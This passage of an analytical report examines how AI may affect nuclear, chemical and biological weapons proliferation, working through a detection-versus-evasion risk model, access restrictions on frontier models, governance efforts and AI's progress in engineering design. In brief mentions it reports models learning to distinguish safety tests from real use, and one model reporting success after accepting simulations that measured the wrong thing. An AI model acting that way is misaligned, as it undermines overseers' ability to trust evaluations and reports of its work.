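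Most states will already have people skilled in using general AI, which also matters for Allison and Herzog's reply. Bajema and Zarka expect programmes to struggle because AI developers and physical scientists have different training and rarely work in the same teams. That is an obstacle for a state building its own AI system around secret data, but a much smaller one if the scientists can use a reliable enough commercial model.

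Some specialists who wrote after the spring of 2026 were more worried. In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic decided in April to restrict its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. They add that several leading developers had recently restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter call today's systems far from perfect but argue that decisions about releasing them can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

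These articles do not show that specialists as a group have changed their minds. Herzog had already made the case for acceleration with Allison in 2025. Being unable to rule out a danger is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the danger exists. Skill at finding software flaws is evidence about work done entirely on a computer, where Bajema and Zarka already expected AI to do well.

Other specialists have not changed their minds. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that imagined AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a real chemical agent in Ukraine. Arnold has worked on arms control for 15 years and Mauroni on chemical and biological defence for 40. They accept that concerns about AI may be valid, but want threat assessments to go beyond proof of concept before those concerns take priority over existing threats. They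 also want policymakers to rely more on historical data, and note that in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database of private groups' involvement with such weapons.

This is mainly an argument about priorities, and it is reasonable when budgets and staff are shrinking. It is weaker as a forecast, because Arnold and Mauroni do not examine what the 2026 models can do, and past incidents are limited evidence about a tool that attackers have only just acquired. Their demand for evidence is still useful, because researchers can gather evidence without waiting for an attack, by running trials of whether AI helps people complete demanding practical work.

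On nuclear weapons, the sceptics have support from the AI industry. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports on workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It concludes that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge, and that AI is more likely to accelerate existing threats than to create new ones. The workshops dealt with theft and sabotage at civilian facilities, so they offer little evidence about a state that produces its own material. The report is also not fully independent of Bajema and Zarka's study, which the Vienna Center published.

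Bajema and Zarka describe three developments that would change their verdict. The first is AI combined with robots, perhaps humanoid ones, that can do hands-on work. The second is frontier models that master the basic laws of physics, biology and chemistry. The third, and most far-reaching, is models that match or exceed human knowledge in every field and begin to advance science by themselves. Weapons programmes' need for tacit knowledge would then decline faster.

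They attach no dates or tests to these conditions, and experts would struggle to agree on when a model had "mastered" physics. The condition about robots is easier to judge, since observers can check whether a machine carries out an unfamiliar procedure in an ordinary civilian laboratory without an expert stepping in. Robots that could do this would undermine the verdict on biological and chemical weapons first, because it depends heavily on the need for hands-on skill. The verdict on nuclear weapons would hold longer, since a state with such robots would still have to obtain uranium and build and run a plant to process it.

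## The view that detection and safeguards decide the outcome

Some specialists think the outcome depends mostly on whether detection keeps up with AI and whether developers keep dangerous capabilities from proliferators. A faster weapons programme can still fail if other governments find it in time, and AI can help only those proliferators who can get access to it. The word "safeguards" can refer to either kind of protection. In the nuclear field it means inspections of civilian nuclear sites around the world by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in AI it means measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

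The most detailed argument about detection is Allison and Herzog's Relative Advantage Index, which covers only nuclear weapons. The Society for Risk Analysis honoured the paper for its impact on the field (Herzog 2025, *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*). Readers can check the index's arithmetic by hand and see which assumptions produce the results.

### How the index works

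The index is P(t) − D(t), where P is proliferators' ability to evade detection, D is the world's ability to detect them, and t is the number of years since 2025. A positive index means proliferators have the advantage. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, which reflects the usual view that detectors are well ahead. The units are arbitrary and don't correspond to any measured quantity.

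P grows along a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 exp(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. At the start the formula gives 120/6, or 20. The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, such as the supply of material, that better design skill can't remove.

Allison and Herzog try three growth rates:

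- *Limited AI*: g = 0.23, a doubling every 36 months, which they compare to the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery.
- *Disruptive AI*: g = 0.33, a doubling every 25 months, close to the traditional pace of computer chips.
- *Transformative AI*: g = 1.19, a doubling every 7 months.

These rates assume that P has no ceiling. With a ceiling, P takes about four years instead of three to go from 20 to 40 in the slow case.

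D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a shock. In 1991, for example, they discovered a large secret programme in Iraq that inspectors had mostly missed. The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights in countries that accept it. In the ordinary version of the model, D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot" version, governments invest heavily and D gains 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6.

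The next formula turns the index into the chance of detecting a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × index))

The chance of detecting a secret programme is about 98% when detectors lead by 10 points, 55% when the two sides are level, and about 12% when proliferators lead by 10 points. It never falls below 10%, since something may always give the programme away. Large investment also makes the curve relating this chance to the lead steeper, raising its steepness parameter from 0.4 to 0.6.

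The paper first gives a simpler version of this formula, without the floor, in which the index has the wrong sign, so detection would become more likely as proliferators pulled ahead. The same error appears in an appendix, but it does not affect the results, which match the version above.

Finally, Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They give each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme. As a check, they count four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Without the two that began before 1991, the rate is 0.06 a year. The true rate may be higher, because they can count only programmes that somebody found.

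The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is the attempt rate times the chance of escaping detection, summed over the ten years.

### The slow case by hand

In the slow case, P reaches 55 after about 6.27 years and draws level with D, which is also 55 because it gained 5 points in year 3. Detectors catch nearly everything until then, but about 90% of attempts escape once proliferators are ahead. With 0.05 attempts a year over the remaining 3.73 years of the decade, the expected number of undetected attempts is 3.73 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.17. This is Allison and Herzog's published result, and it corresponds to a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt.

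The same shortcut, years left after the crossing multiplied by 0.045, nearly reproduces their other results too.

| Growth of P | Detection | P overtakes D in year | Shortcut | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in 36 months | Ordinary | 6.27 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Doubles in 25 months | Ordinary | 4.37 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Doubles in 7 months | Ordinary | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Doubles in 36 months | Large investment | Not within ten years | 0.00 | 0.00 |
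| Doubles in 25 months | Large investment | 7.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Doubles in 7 months | Large investment | 1.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The shortcut works because the detection curve is so steep that it acts almost like a switch. The model's risk estimate therefore depends mostly on the crossing date, which follows from the assumed starting points, growth rate and upgrades.

This is why risk in the fastest case can't rise much above 0.40, since even if proliferators were ahead for the whole decade the total would be only 10 × 0.045, or 0.45. For the same reason, the near-zero risk in the slow case with large investment depends on ending the calculation at ten years, when P is at 80 and D at 82. Without another upgrade, P overtakes D about four months later.

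### When success tempts others

Allison and Herzog also consider an "opportunistic" version, in which a large lead for proliferators tempts more states to try. The attempt rate rises with the index, up to four times its original level. They reason that states can't easily judge a small advantage, so most of the rise comes when the lead is around 40 points.

In the slow case this changes nothing, because P never gets far enough ahead. In the middle case the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.26 to 0.36. In the fastest case it rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt. Large investment in detection reduces the expected number in the fastest case from 1.44 to 0.90.

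That reduction occurs because a higher D keeps P's eventual lead to about 38 points instead of 61, so fewer states are tempted to try. Detectors still catch few programmes, which is why the same investment achieved almost nothing in the fastest case when the attempt rate was fixed. In the model, then, detection can deter states even when it rarely catches them, provided that they notice the difference between a large disadvantage for detectors and a very large one.

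Allison and Herzog chose the fourfold limit to represent two or three states that had previously held back, and they say the choice rests on plausibility rather than historical precedent. Raising the limit from one to five times the original rate more than doubles the ten-year risk, so the model's most alarming number depends heavily on a guess about how states will behave.

They also recommend raising the 10% floor, for example by sampling the environment for radioactive traces over a wider area. They write that a 15% floor would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but by their own formula it would cut the risk by only about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape would fall from 90% to 85%. Wider sampling may still be worthwhile, but the model supports it much less than they suggest.

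### What the index leaves out

Allison and Herzog call their model a heuristic and say they did not build it to predict the future. It is useful for showing that a decade's risk depends heavily on when proliferators pull ahead. But they assume, without offering measurements, that proliferators get better at evading detection at the same pace as AI becomes more skilled, so the model can't establish whether proliferators will pull ahead.

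Because the model has no access lag, the time an attempt takes does not affect its chance of being detected. This omits what may be the most direct connection between faster programmes and detection, which is that other governments have less time to discover them. As an illustration, if other governments had a 20% chance of discovering a secret programme in each year it ran, a ten-year programme would have an 11% chance of finishing undiscovered. If AI cut the time to five years, the chance would rise to 33%, even if the proliferator were no better at hiding.

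Detection also doesn't stop a weapons programme by itself. North Korea's restarted programme is one of the four secret efforts that the world discovered, yet the country now has nuclear weapons. Syria's programme ended because Israel bombed the reactor. The model counts only undetected attempts as risk, so it classifies both cases as successes for detection.

Even so, the risk of discovery may affect how a state pursues the bomb. Allison and Herzog draw on the political scientist Vipin Narang, who distinguishes states that hedge from those that hide a programme or sprint openly for a weapon. Hedging states build up civilian technology and put off the decision to build a weapon. Strong detection makes hiding riskier and hedging more attractive. Because a hedging state has no weapon to find, good detection could mean that fewer countries build weapons but more come close to being able to.

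### The model's speeds and the measured speed of AI

Allison and Herzog treated a seven-month doubling time as the fast end of what was plausible. AI has since progressed faster than that on the best-known measure, the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts.

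In a January update, METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The middle case fits the data even less well. Allison and Herzog chose 25 months partly because that was the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes and o3 of about two hours, a 35-fold increase. The time horizon therefore doubled about five times in the period that Allison and Herzog count as one doubling.

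The fastest figures may overstate progress, because models of the past few years passed through a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that this changed the doubling times by less than 10%, though the time horizons themselves were less certain.

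The newest models are harder to measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. That month METR used a different measure to assess progress at one developer, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

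Putting these speeds into the index makes little difference, because the fastest case was already close to the model's maximum. With a doubling time of 89 days, P overtakes D after about five months, and the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

It matters much more whether skill at METR's tasks carries over to hiding a nuclear programme. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. Hiding a programme is messy because it involves buildings, purchases and people who may talk. A model can become far better at programming without helping anyone build a factory that is smaller or gives off less heat. The slow case could therefore still describe evasion best, even though AI is improving faster than in the fastest case.

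### AI on the detectors' side

AI can also help people trying to detect weapons programs. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, producing more images than analysts could study by eye, and AI can search them for changes. Newer satellites carry heat sensors that can reveal a working reactor or enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog report that combining heat data with AI has shown early promise, but detection without human analysts remains difficult because states disguise their sites.

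AI also helps combine weak evidence from different sources. The organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, drawing on ground vibrations, low-frequency sound, underwater sound and traces of radioactivity. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade, financial and shipping records for suspicious purchases. The IAEA is trying out automated video analysis and "digital twins", computer models of a plant whose predictions inspectors can compare with what the plant does.

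If these tools improve as fast as AI does, the index's assumption that D rises only in occasional steps is too pessimistic. At the opposite extreme, if D started at 50 and grew along the same curve as P, P would never overtake it. By the same formulas, the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest case would be about 0.13 instead of 0.40.

Allison and Herzog, however, expect detection to lag because detection tools, unlike general AI, have few buyers and have to be developed specially. A promising program may also sit unused for years while officials deal with objections about sovereignty, commercial secrets and whether the program works. They therefore propose an international initiative to offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, develop new sensors with companies and speed up their use. Experts in the initiative would also look for new routes to proliferation, so that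 people working on detection could prepare before a crisis.

Some of the delay has a good purpose. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) says that AI must not weaken existing standards for monitoring, including the ability to explain a finding, trace its data and hold a person accountable for the judgment. Meeting those standards takes time, but they matter because false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If a secret programme begins only once in 20 years, a tool that raises one false alarm a year would produce about 20 for every real programme, even if it never missed one. An accusation based on a false alarm might provoke a needless crisis, and repeated false alarms might lead governments to ignore the tool.

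They also want developers to protect the monitoring models, since a proliferator with access to one could use it to avoid detection. Better AI for detectors might therefore help proliferators too.

Detection is less useful against biological weapons because much of the equipment is in ordinary civilian use, so preventing AI from giving dangerous help matters more for these weapons.

### Restricting the most capable models

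A developer worried about a model can keep it private, offer it to selected users, or release it to everyone with safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, though its concern was hacking, not weapons. About two months later, in June, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

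Companies have a strong reason to keep such periods short. Herzog and colleagues note that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often not restricted commercially valuable models. They want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The security experts are necessary because a developer may notice a new capability in a model without knowing whether it would matter to a weapons programme.

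Refusal safeguards are meant to block dangerous help while leaving the model useful for ordinary science. This is easier when a request is specific to weapons. But much of what a state's programme needs is ordinary engineering, such as working out why a machine vibrates, and a developer can't refuse to help with that without turning away its industrial customers. Refusals should therefore hinder an inexperienced private group more than a state with its own specialists, who can ask narrow questions and fill in the rest themselves.

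It is uncertain how much safeguards reduce the risk, and most of the numbers come from forecasters' judgments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities and that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, according to a summary of the same title (Fattahi, 2026). If a model behaves differently during tests, a good test result is weaker evidence that its safeguards will hold.

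### How long open-weight models trail

A company's restrictions on its own model work only while proliferators can't get a similar model elsewhere. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop users from removing its safeguards. Unless governments also restrict open-weight releases, restricting access can therefore keep a capability from proliferators for at most roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models.

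The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the frontier, but no single number would describe the gap well. METR expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so an open-weight model could match the frontier in programming and still be well behind in diagnosing laboratory problems. For proliferation, the relevant gap is in the particular skill that a programme lacks.

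By the index's rough estimate, large investment in detection delays the date when P overtakes D by four months in the fastest case, from year 1.07 to year 1.41. Keeping the relevant AI out of proliferators' hands for four months longer would have about the same effect. Either would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts only from 0.40 to 0.39, and a delay would need to last years to make a large difference. In the slow case, investment in detection delays the date by about four years, far more than the open-weight delay could.

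Allison and Herzog therefore conclude that if AI advances very quickly, governments should put more effort into controlling its spread and reducing states' reasons to want the bomb. They suggest that the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive civilian goods, should cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation. Such a rule would have to take effect before a model is published, because downloads do not go through customs checks.

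A few months could still be useful. Developers could give inspectors and security experts early access, and governments could decide which capabilities need tighter control. But institutions would have to act within months, and Allison and Herzog themselves describe agencies that take years to adopt a promising detection tool.

### Attempts at common rules

The Asilomar Process is an attempt to build such institutions. More than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in April 2026. The conference's five-person secretariat, which included Herzog, adopted seven principles based on the discussions and published them in June.

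Several of the principles directly address proliferation. One is that AI developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they make weapons easier to obtain, and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. Another is that restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities should be combined with efforts to reduce the incentives to acquire them. The index uses the same reasoning, since reducing the temptation to try can matter more in it than better sensors. Others concern human control over the use of nuclear weapons, disinformation, and attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

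Berke and colleagues present the principles as an agenda for further work. They set no capability threshold at which a developer must withhold a model and no penalty for ignoring them. The secretariat, not the participating companies or governments, adopted them. The effect of the principles will depend on whether developers agree to specific tests and accept the results when a valuable product fails.

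Governments have made less progress. In 2026 the members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, met for four weeks to review it. The second revision of the draft outcome called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times and measures to reduce the risks from AI. Elbahtimy writes in *One Day To Go* that the third revision replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews reports that the deleted language concerned AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order and manage the use of nuclear weapons, and that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts.

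The conference then failed to agree on an outcome document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the impasse largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran rejected, so AI was not the main reason. The deleted passage was about the use of existing weapons, so restoring it would not have limited how much AI can help a state trying to build its first.

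## How far AI can automate engineering design

AI became good at part of engineering design in 2026, which matters for any proliferator that has to adapt a borrowed design. Once someone has described a component to a computer, an AI model can often improve its design with very little help. AI is worse at deciding what the component has to do and at getting a reliable one made.

### The design loop

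Suppose a company needs a steel bracket to hold a water pump to a wall. Its engineer would go round a loop like this:

1. **Requirements.** How heavy is the pump, how hard does it shake, and how many years must the bracket last?
2. **Geometry.** The engineer draws the bracket in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores it as an exact three-dimensional model.
3. **Simulation.** A program divides the model into thousands of small pieces and calculates how much each one stretches or bends under load.
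4. **Manufacturability.** Can the workshop's machines reach every surface, and can a welder get a torch into the corner?
5. **Test.** Someone makes a bracket, bolts a pump to it and switches it on.
6. **Revision.** If the bracket cracks or hums, the engineer finds out why and changes the drawing, or discovers that one of the requirements was wrong.

AI agents are models that use software tools over many steps without a person directing each step. They now do much of the computer work of creating a design's geometry, simulating it and revising it. They can also check a design against written manufacturing rules. People still set the requirements, prepare or check the simulation, and make and test the part.

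### Improving a part that people have set up

The strongest result concerns a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent to reduce the strain in the bends of the metal, where damage begins. The new design had to open as wide as the original without shortening more as it expanded or using more metal. GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model but was limited to 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design.

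GPT-6 Astra cut the strain by 32% (measured at the 90th percentile of the bends), with AI fees of $19. Tosca, an industrial program for optimising shapes, cut it by 10% with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving. Tosca moves a part's surface in small steps, so it could not change the stent's proportions as the AI did. When Tosca started from an early redesign by the AI, the strain ended 20% below the original. Starostina and colleagues add that an expert might well get better results from Tosca with different settings.

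The AI seems to have used the simulation results, not just general knowledge about stents. The researchers replayed part of the run with the results shuffled, so that the wrong bends appeared most strained. The AI adjusted the most strained bends only when it had the real results. They ran each version only twice, so this is suggestive at best.

People had done much of the work beforehand. They wrote the simulation, chose the limits and built the scheme of 1,650 values, which fits only this stent. In an easier exercise, the researchers had six models write their own simulation of a simple bar. Five produced a working study in most sessions, but the weakest model reported success after accepting simulations that measured the wrong thing.

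The requirements also left out crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto a balloon before it goes into the patient. The two-hour simulation skipped this step to save time. The researchers later put one of the AI's earlier designs through a fuller simulation, which took 39 hours. The design still beat the original, with 63% less damage at its worst spot, but it needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring bends touched when the stent was fully closed. A human designer using the same simplified simulation could have missed these problems too. Such problems tend to appear late, and engineers then have to revisit the requirements.

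### Inventing a mechanism

The stent's basic layout was fixed from the start. An engineer inventing a mechanism has no layout to start from and must make sure the mechanism works. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) points out that many CAD benchmarks reward a model for matching a reference shape, whereas an engineer needs a part that meets physical requirements.

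In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-designed mechanisms work. They asked four models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps to alarm clocks and coin sorters, and mostly let the models decide how each would operate. A design passed only if its parts did not collide and it did everything requested when tested in a physics simulation. Each model had one attempt at each mechanism, with three hours of working time.

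At least one of the four models solved 34 of the 46. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex. All four models did worst on mechanisms that depend on parts gripping, sliding or locking against each other.

Success depended heavily on how much help the models had with testing. Zhang and colleagues varied this for two of them:

| What the model had | GPT-6 Astra, solved of 46 | Grok 4.6, solved of 46 |
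|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| The requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Prepared tests that reported only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| Prepared tests that also reported what went wrong | 22 | 19 |

GPT-6 Astra scored zero partly because it handed in unfinished work in some runs. Even so, it solved only eight mechanisms when it had a simulator and chose its own tests, compared with 22 when it had prepared tests and detailed feedback. In one case it tested an alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately but never tested the whole sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm, and one of the wheels turned out to collide with the alarm lever.

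With the prepared tests, models could repair faults that a quick check would miss. Claude Fable's gripper passed a short trial, but a repeated-use test showed that the object tipped when released, so the next grasp missed it. The model widened the gripper's pads and the surface the object rested on, and the second grasp then held.

A proliferator with good engineers could write tests like these for its own problem. A group without such engineers would have to rely on the model to choose the tests, and the models did much worse at that.

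### Preparing a design for the factory

A factory usually needs a technical drawing, instructions for its cutting machines and a model file that other engineers can edit. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of this work with 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. Seven AI models had to operate the program by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. The best, GPT-5.4, completed 17.5% of the tasks, while an expert who tried each task once completed 87%. None of the seven completed any of the 20 tasks in machining, simulation or technical drawing.

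These scores probably understate what AI can do now, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models than those Dong and colleagues tested. Using a mouse is also awkward for language models, but that does not explain all the failures. When the researchers let the models type commands instead on 50 of the tasks, the best score was 16%. The most common fault was a file with the wrong internal structure, which an engineer could not reopen to change an earlier step.

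That fault matters to a manufacturer that needs a file it can edit because it expects to revise a product for twenty years, but it may not matter to a small team that wants one working part.

The low scores are consistent with the stent result. Starostina and colleagues' software built, meshed and simulated each design automatically, so their model only had to choose good values. Dong and colleagues' models had to carry out every step themselves and save a correct file at the end.

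Engineering companies are also trying to automate some of the surrounding work. *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the contractors MAIRE and Fluor, which design and build industrial plants, are developing AI tools for planning, reviewing 3D models and checking piping diagrams against the rules. An error in a diagram is cheap to correct before anyone has installed the pipes. These two large firms expect AI to help with such tasks, but the tools are still in development, so this case doesn't yet show how much time they save.

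A survey by SimScale suggests that most firms have adopted AI but few have mature programmes (Heiny 2026, *How Engineering Leaders Can Avoid AI Pilot Purgatory*). SimScale sells engineering simulation software, so it has a commercial interest in both findings.

### Why software moved faster

Automation has gone much further in software engineering. During 2026, software engineers used AI agents to rewrite very large programs in days or months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild 25 real programs without human help or access to the original code.

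An AI agent can run a program within seconds of writing it, read the error message and try again, hundreds of times a day. This works especially well for rewriting an existing program, because the agent can give both versions the same input and check the new output against the old. Someone designing a new bracket has no existing bracket that is correct in every detail to compare it with.

Unlike a finished program, which is itself the product and can be copied for almost nothing, a finished CAD file still has to be made into a metal part, and each copy of the part takes material and machine time.

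Simulation gives hardware designers some of the same advantage, but more slowly and less reliably. GPT-6 Astra's stent run took 35 hours for 14 new designs. The 14 simulations took two hours each, or 28 hours if run one after another, and most were because the laboratory shared its software licences with colleagues. A richer laboratory could have run more of them at once, so money can reduce this delay. But a simulation can reveal only the problems it was built to model, as the crimping showed, and someone eventually has to build the part and use it.

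In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of employees, and in the research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts. A poor first attempt costs more in hardware than in software, where automatic tests often catch it within minutes. A workshop may find the fault only after buying and cutting the metal.

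That finding comes from research work, so it may not apply fully to engineering. GPT-6 Astra kept revising the stent through six rounds, though three-quarters of the improvement came from the first. It had a fixed objective and a score for every design, which makes it easy to see that a design can still be improved. Much engineering work has no such score until the part is in use.

### The aerospace cost argument

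Hardware could still become much cheaper if intellectual work accounts for most of its cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article for AI Frontiers, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without progress in robotics. This argument assumes that AI will be able to do most of the intellectual work in aerospace and that this work makes up most of the cost. The article is about rivalry between nuclear powers, but the cost argument would apply to most complicated hardware.

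To support the first premise, Pimpale points out that AI has improved at roughly the same rate in many fields, and that AI companies are now working on electrical engineering and 3D modelling. Pimpale also accepts that AI is far less mature in these fields than in software. Even if it improves at the same rate in both, it will therefore reach a useful level later in these fields, possibly by years.

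AI also still performs unevenly across the kinds of work an aerospace company does. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on difficult professional tasks in 11 fields, including hardware design. In early November the best model scored 12% overall, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Pimpale counts finance, legal work and compliance among the costs AI could cut most completely. However, the GDPx tasks are deliberately hard, so a zero does not mean AI can't handle a company's routine contracts. The forecast is for the mid-2030s, and models have improved fast enough that today's scores are weak evidence against it. The first premise is plausible, though nobody has yet shown it for engineering as a whole.

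The second premise is easier to check, because Pimpale gives the spending of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis; also test facilities, propellant and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, compliance, business development |
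| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Welding, assembly and launch work, manufacturing and quality engineers, bought parts and materials |

If AI made everything in the first two rows free, which is more than Pimpale claims, 31% of the spending would remain at one company and 51% at the other. To cut the total by 90%, the cost of revenues would also have to fall, by about two-thirds at the first company and four-fifths at the second.

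Pimpale replies that the price of bought parts also covers a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of research and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. If AI made suppliers' engineering cheaper, their prices could fall as well, which the simple sum above leaves out.

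The argument is good, but it understates how much of testing is physical work. AI could plan the tests on a star tracker and write the reports, but someone still has to put the device on a vibration table and in a vacuum chamber and wait for the results. Pimpale also cites a measure that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. This ranking compares aerospace with other industries but does not measure how much of its work AI could do, and real estate has about the same score.

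The spending figures therefore support a cost cut of half or two-thirds much better than a tenfold one. Even the smaller cut may be optimistic for a project that mainly copies an established design, since it would spend less on research and AI would have less to save. Lower costs would help a weapons programme that is short of money, but would not necessarily make it finish sooner.

### Adding 3D printing

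Additive manufacturing shortens the step from design to part. A printer can often make a curved or hollow shape almost as easily as a plain one. An AI agent could propose several versions of the pump bracket, and an engineer could print and try them without making a new mould or fixture for each. This would give hardware designers some of the quick feedback that programmers have.

Zhang and colleagues printed and assembled several of their mechanisms as examples, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-powered timer, but did not count them in the scores. They warn that friction, small errors in size, misalignment and variation in the material can decide whether parts slide or jam. Very fine details may not survive manufacture. In its last two stent designs, GPT-6 Astra added bumps of 0.01 to 0.02 millimetres to some of the bends, and the simulation did not account for manufacturing tolerances.

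The hardest question about a load-bearing metal part is often how strong the material is. A workshop that buys a steel bar can get a certificate of its properties from the supplier. A metal printer creates the material and the shape together, so the strength depends on the powder, the machine's settings and the printing direction, and can differ between two parts made from the same file. A stress simulation has to assume a strength, so a design that passes may still break if the printed metal is weaker than assumed.

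Printed metal parts also tend to have rough surfaces, so a machinist may have to finish the holes and the faces that meet other parts. Heat treatment often has to relieve stresses left by printing. Inspectors then have to check for internal cracks and pores, for example with X-rays, or cut up samples and test them. AI can help choose printer settings and read the X-ray images, though here too a newcomer lacks the records to train it. Combining AI with 3D printing therefore saves the most time on prototypes and lightly loaded parts, and less on parts whose failure would be serious.

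### Attempts to use AI for weapons engineering

Some people already want this kind of help for weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attempts to use a model for weapons work do not show that anyone obtained a working weapon or finished one sooner.

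The models still have some use for such work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same month, reports that models did some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. The tests covered conventional weapons and finding people from scraps of information, so they provide little evidence about the materials and plants that a nuclear programme needs.

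## Whether AI advice can replace hands-on experience

Even with a design, first attempts often fail. If beginners with an AI model can diagnose and fix these failures, they may not need the years of practice or the visits to a working laboratory that beginners needed in the past. Troubleshooting is therefore a good test of the argument that tacit knowledge will continue to slow proliferators.

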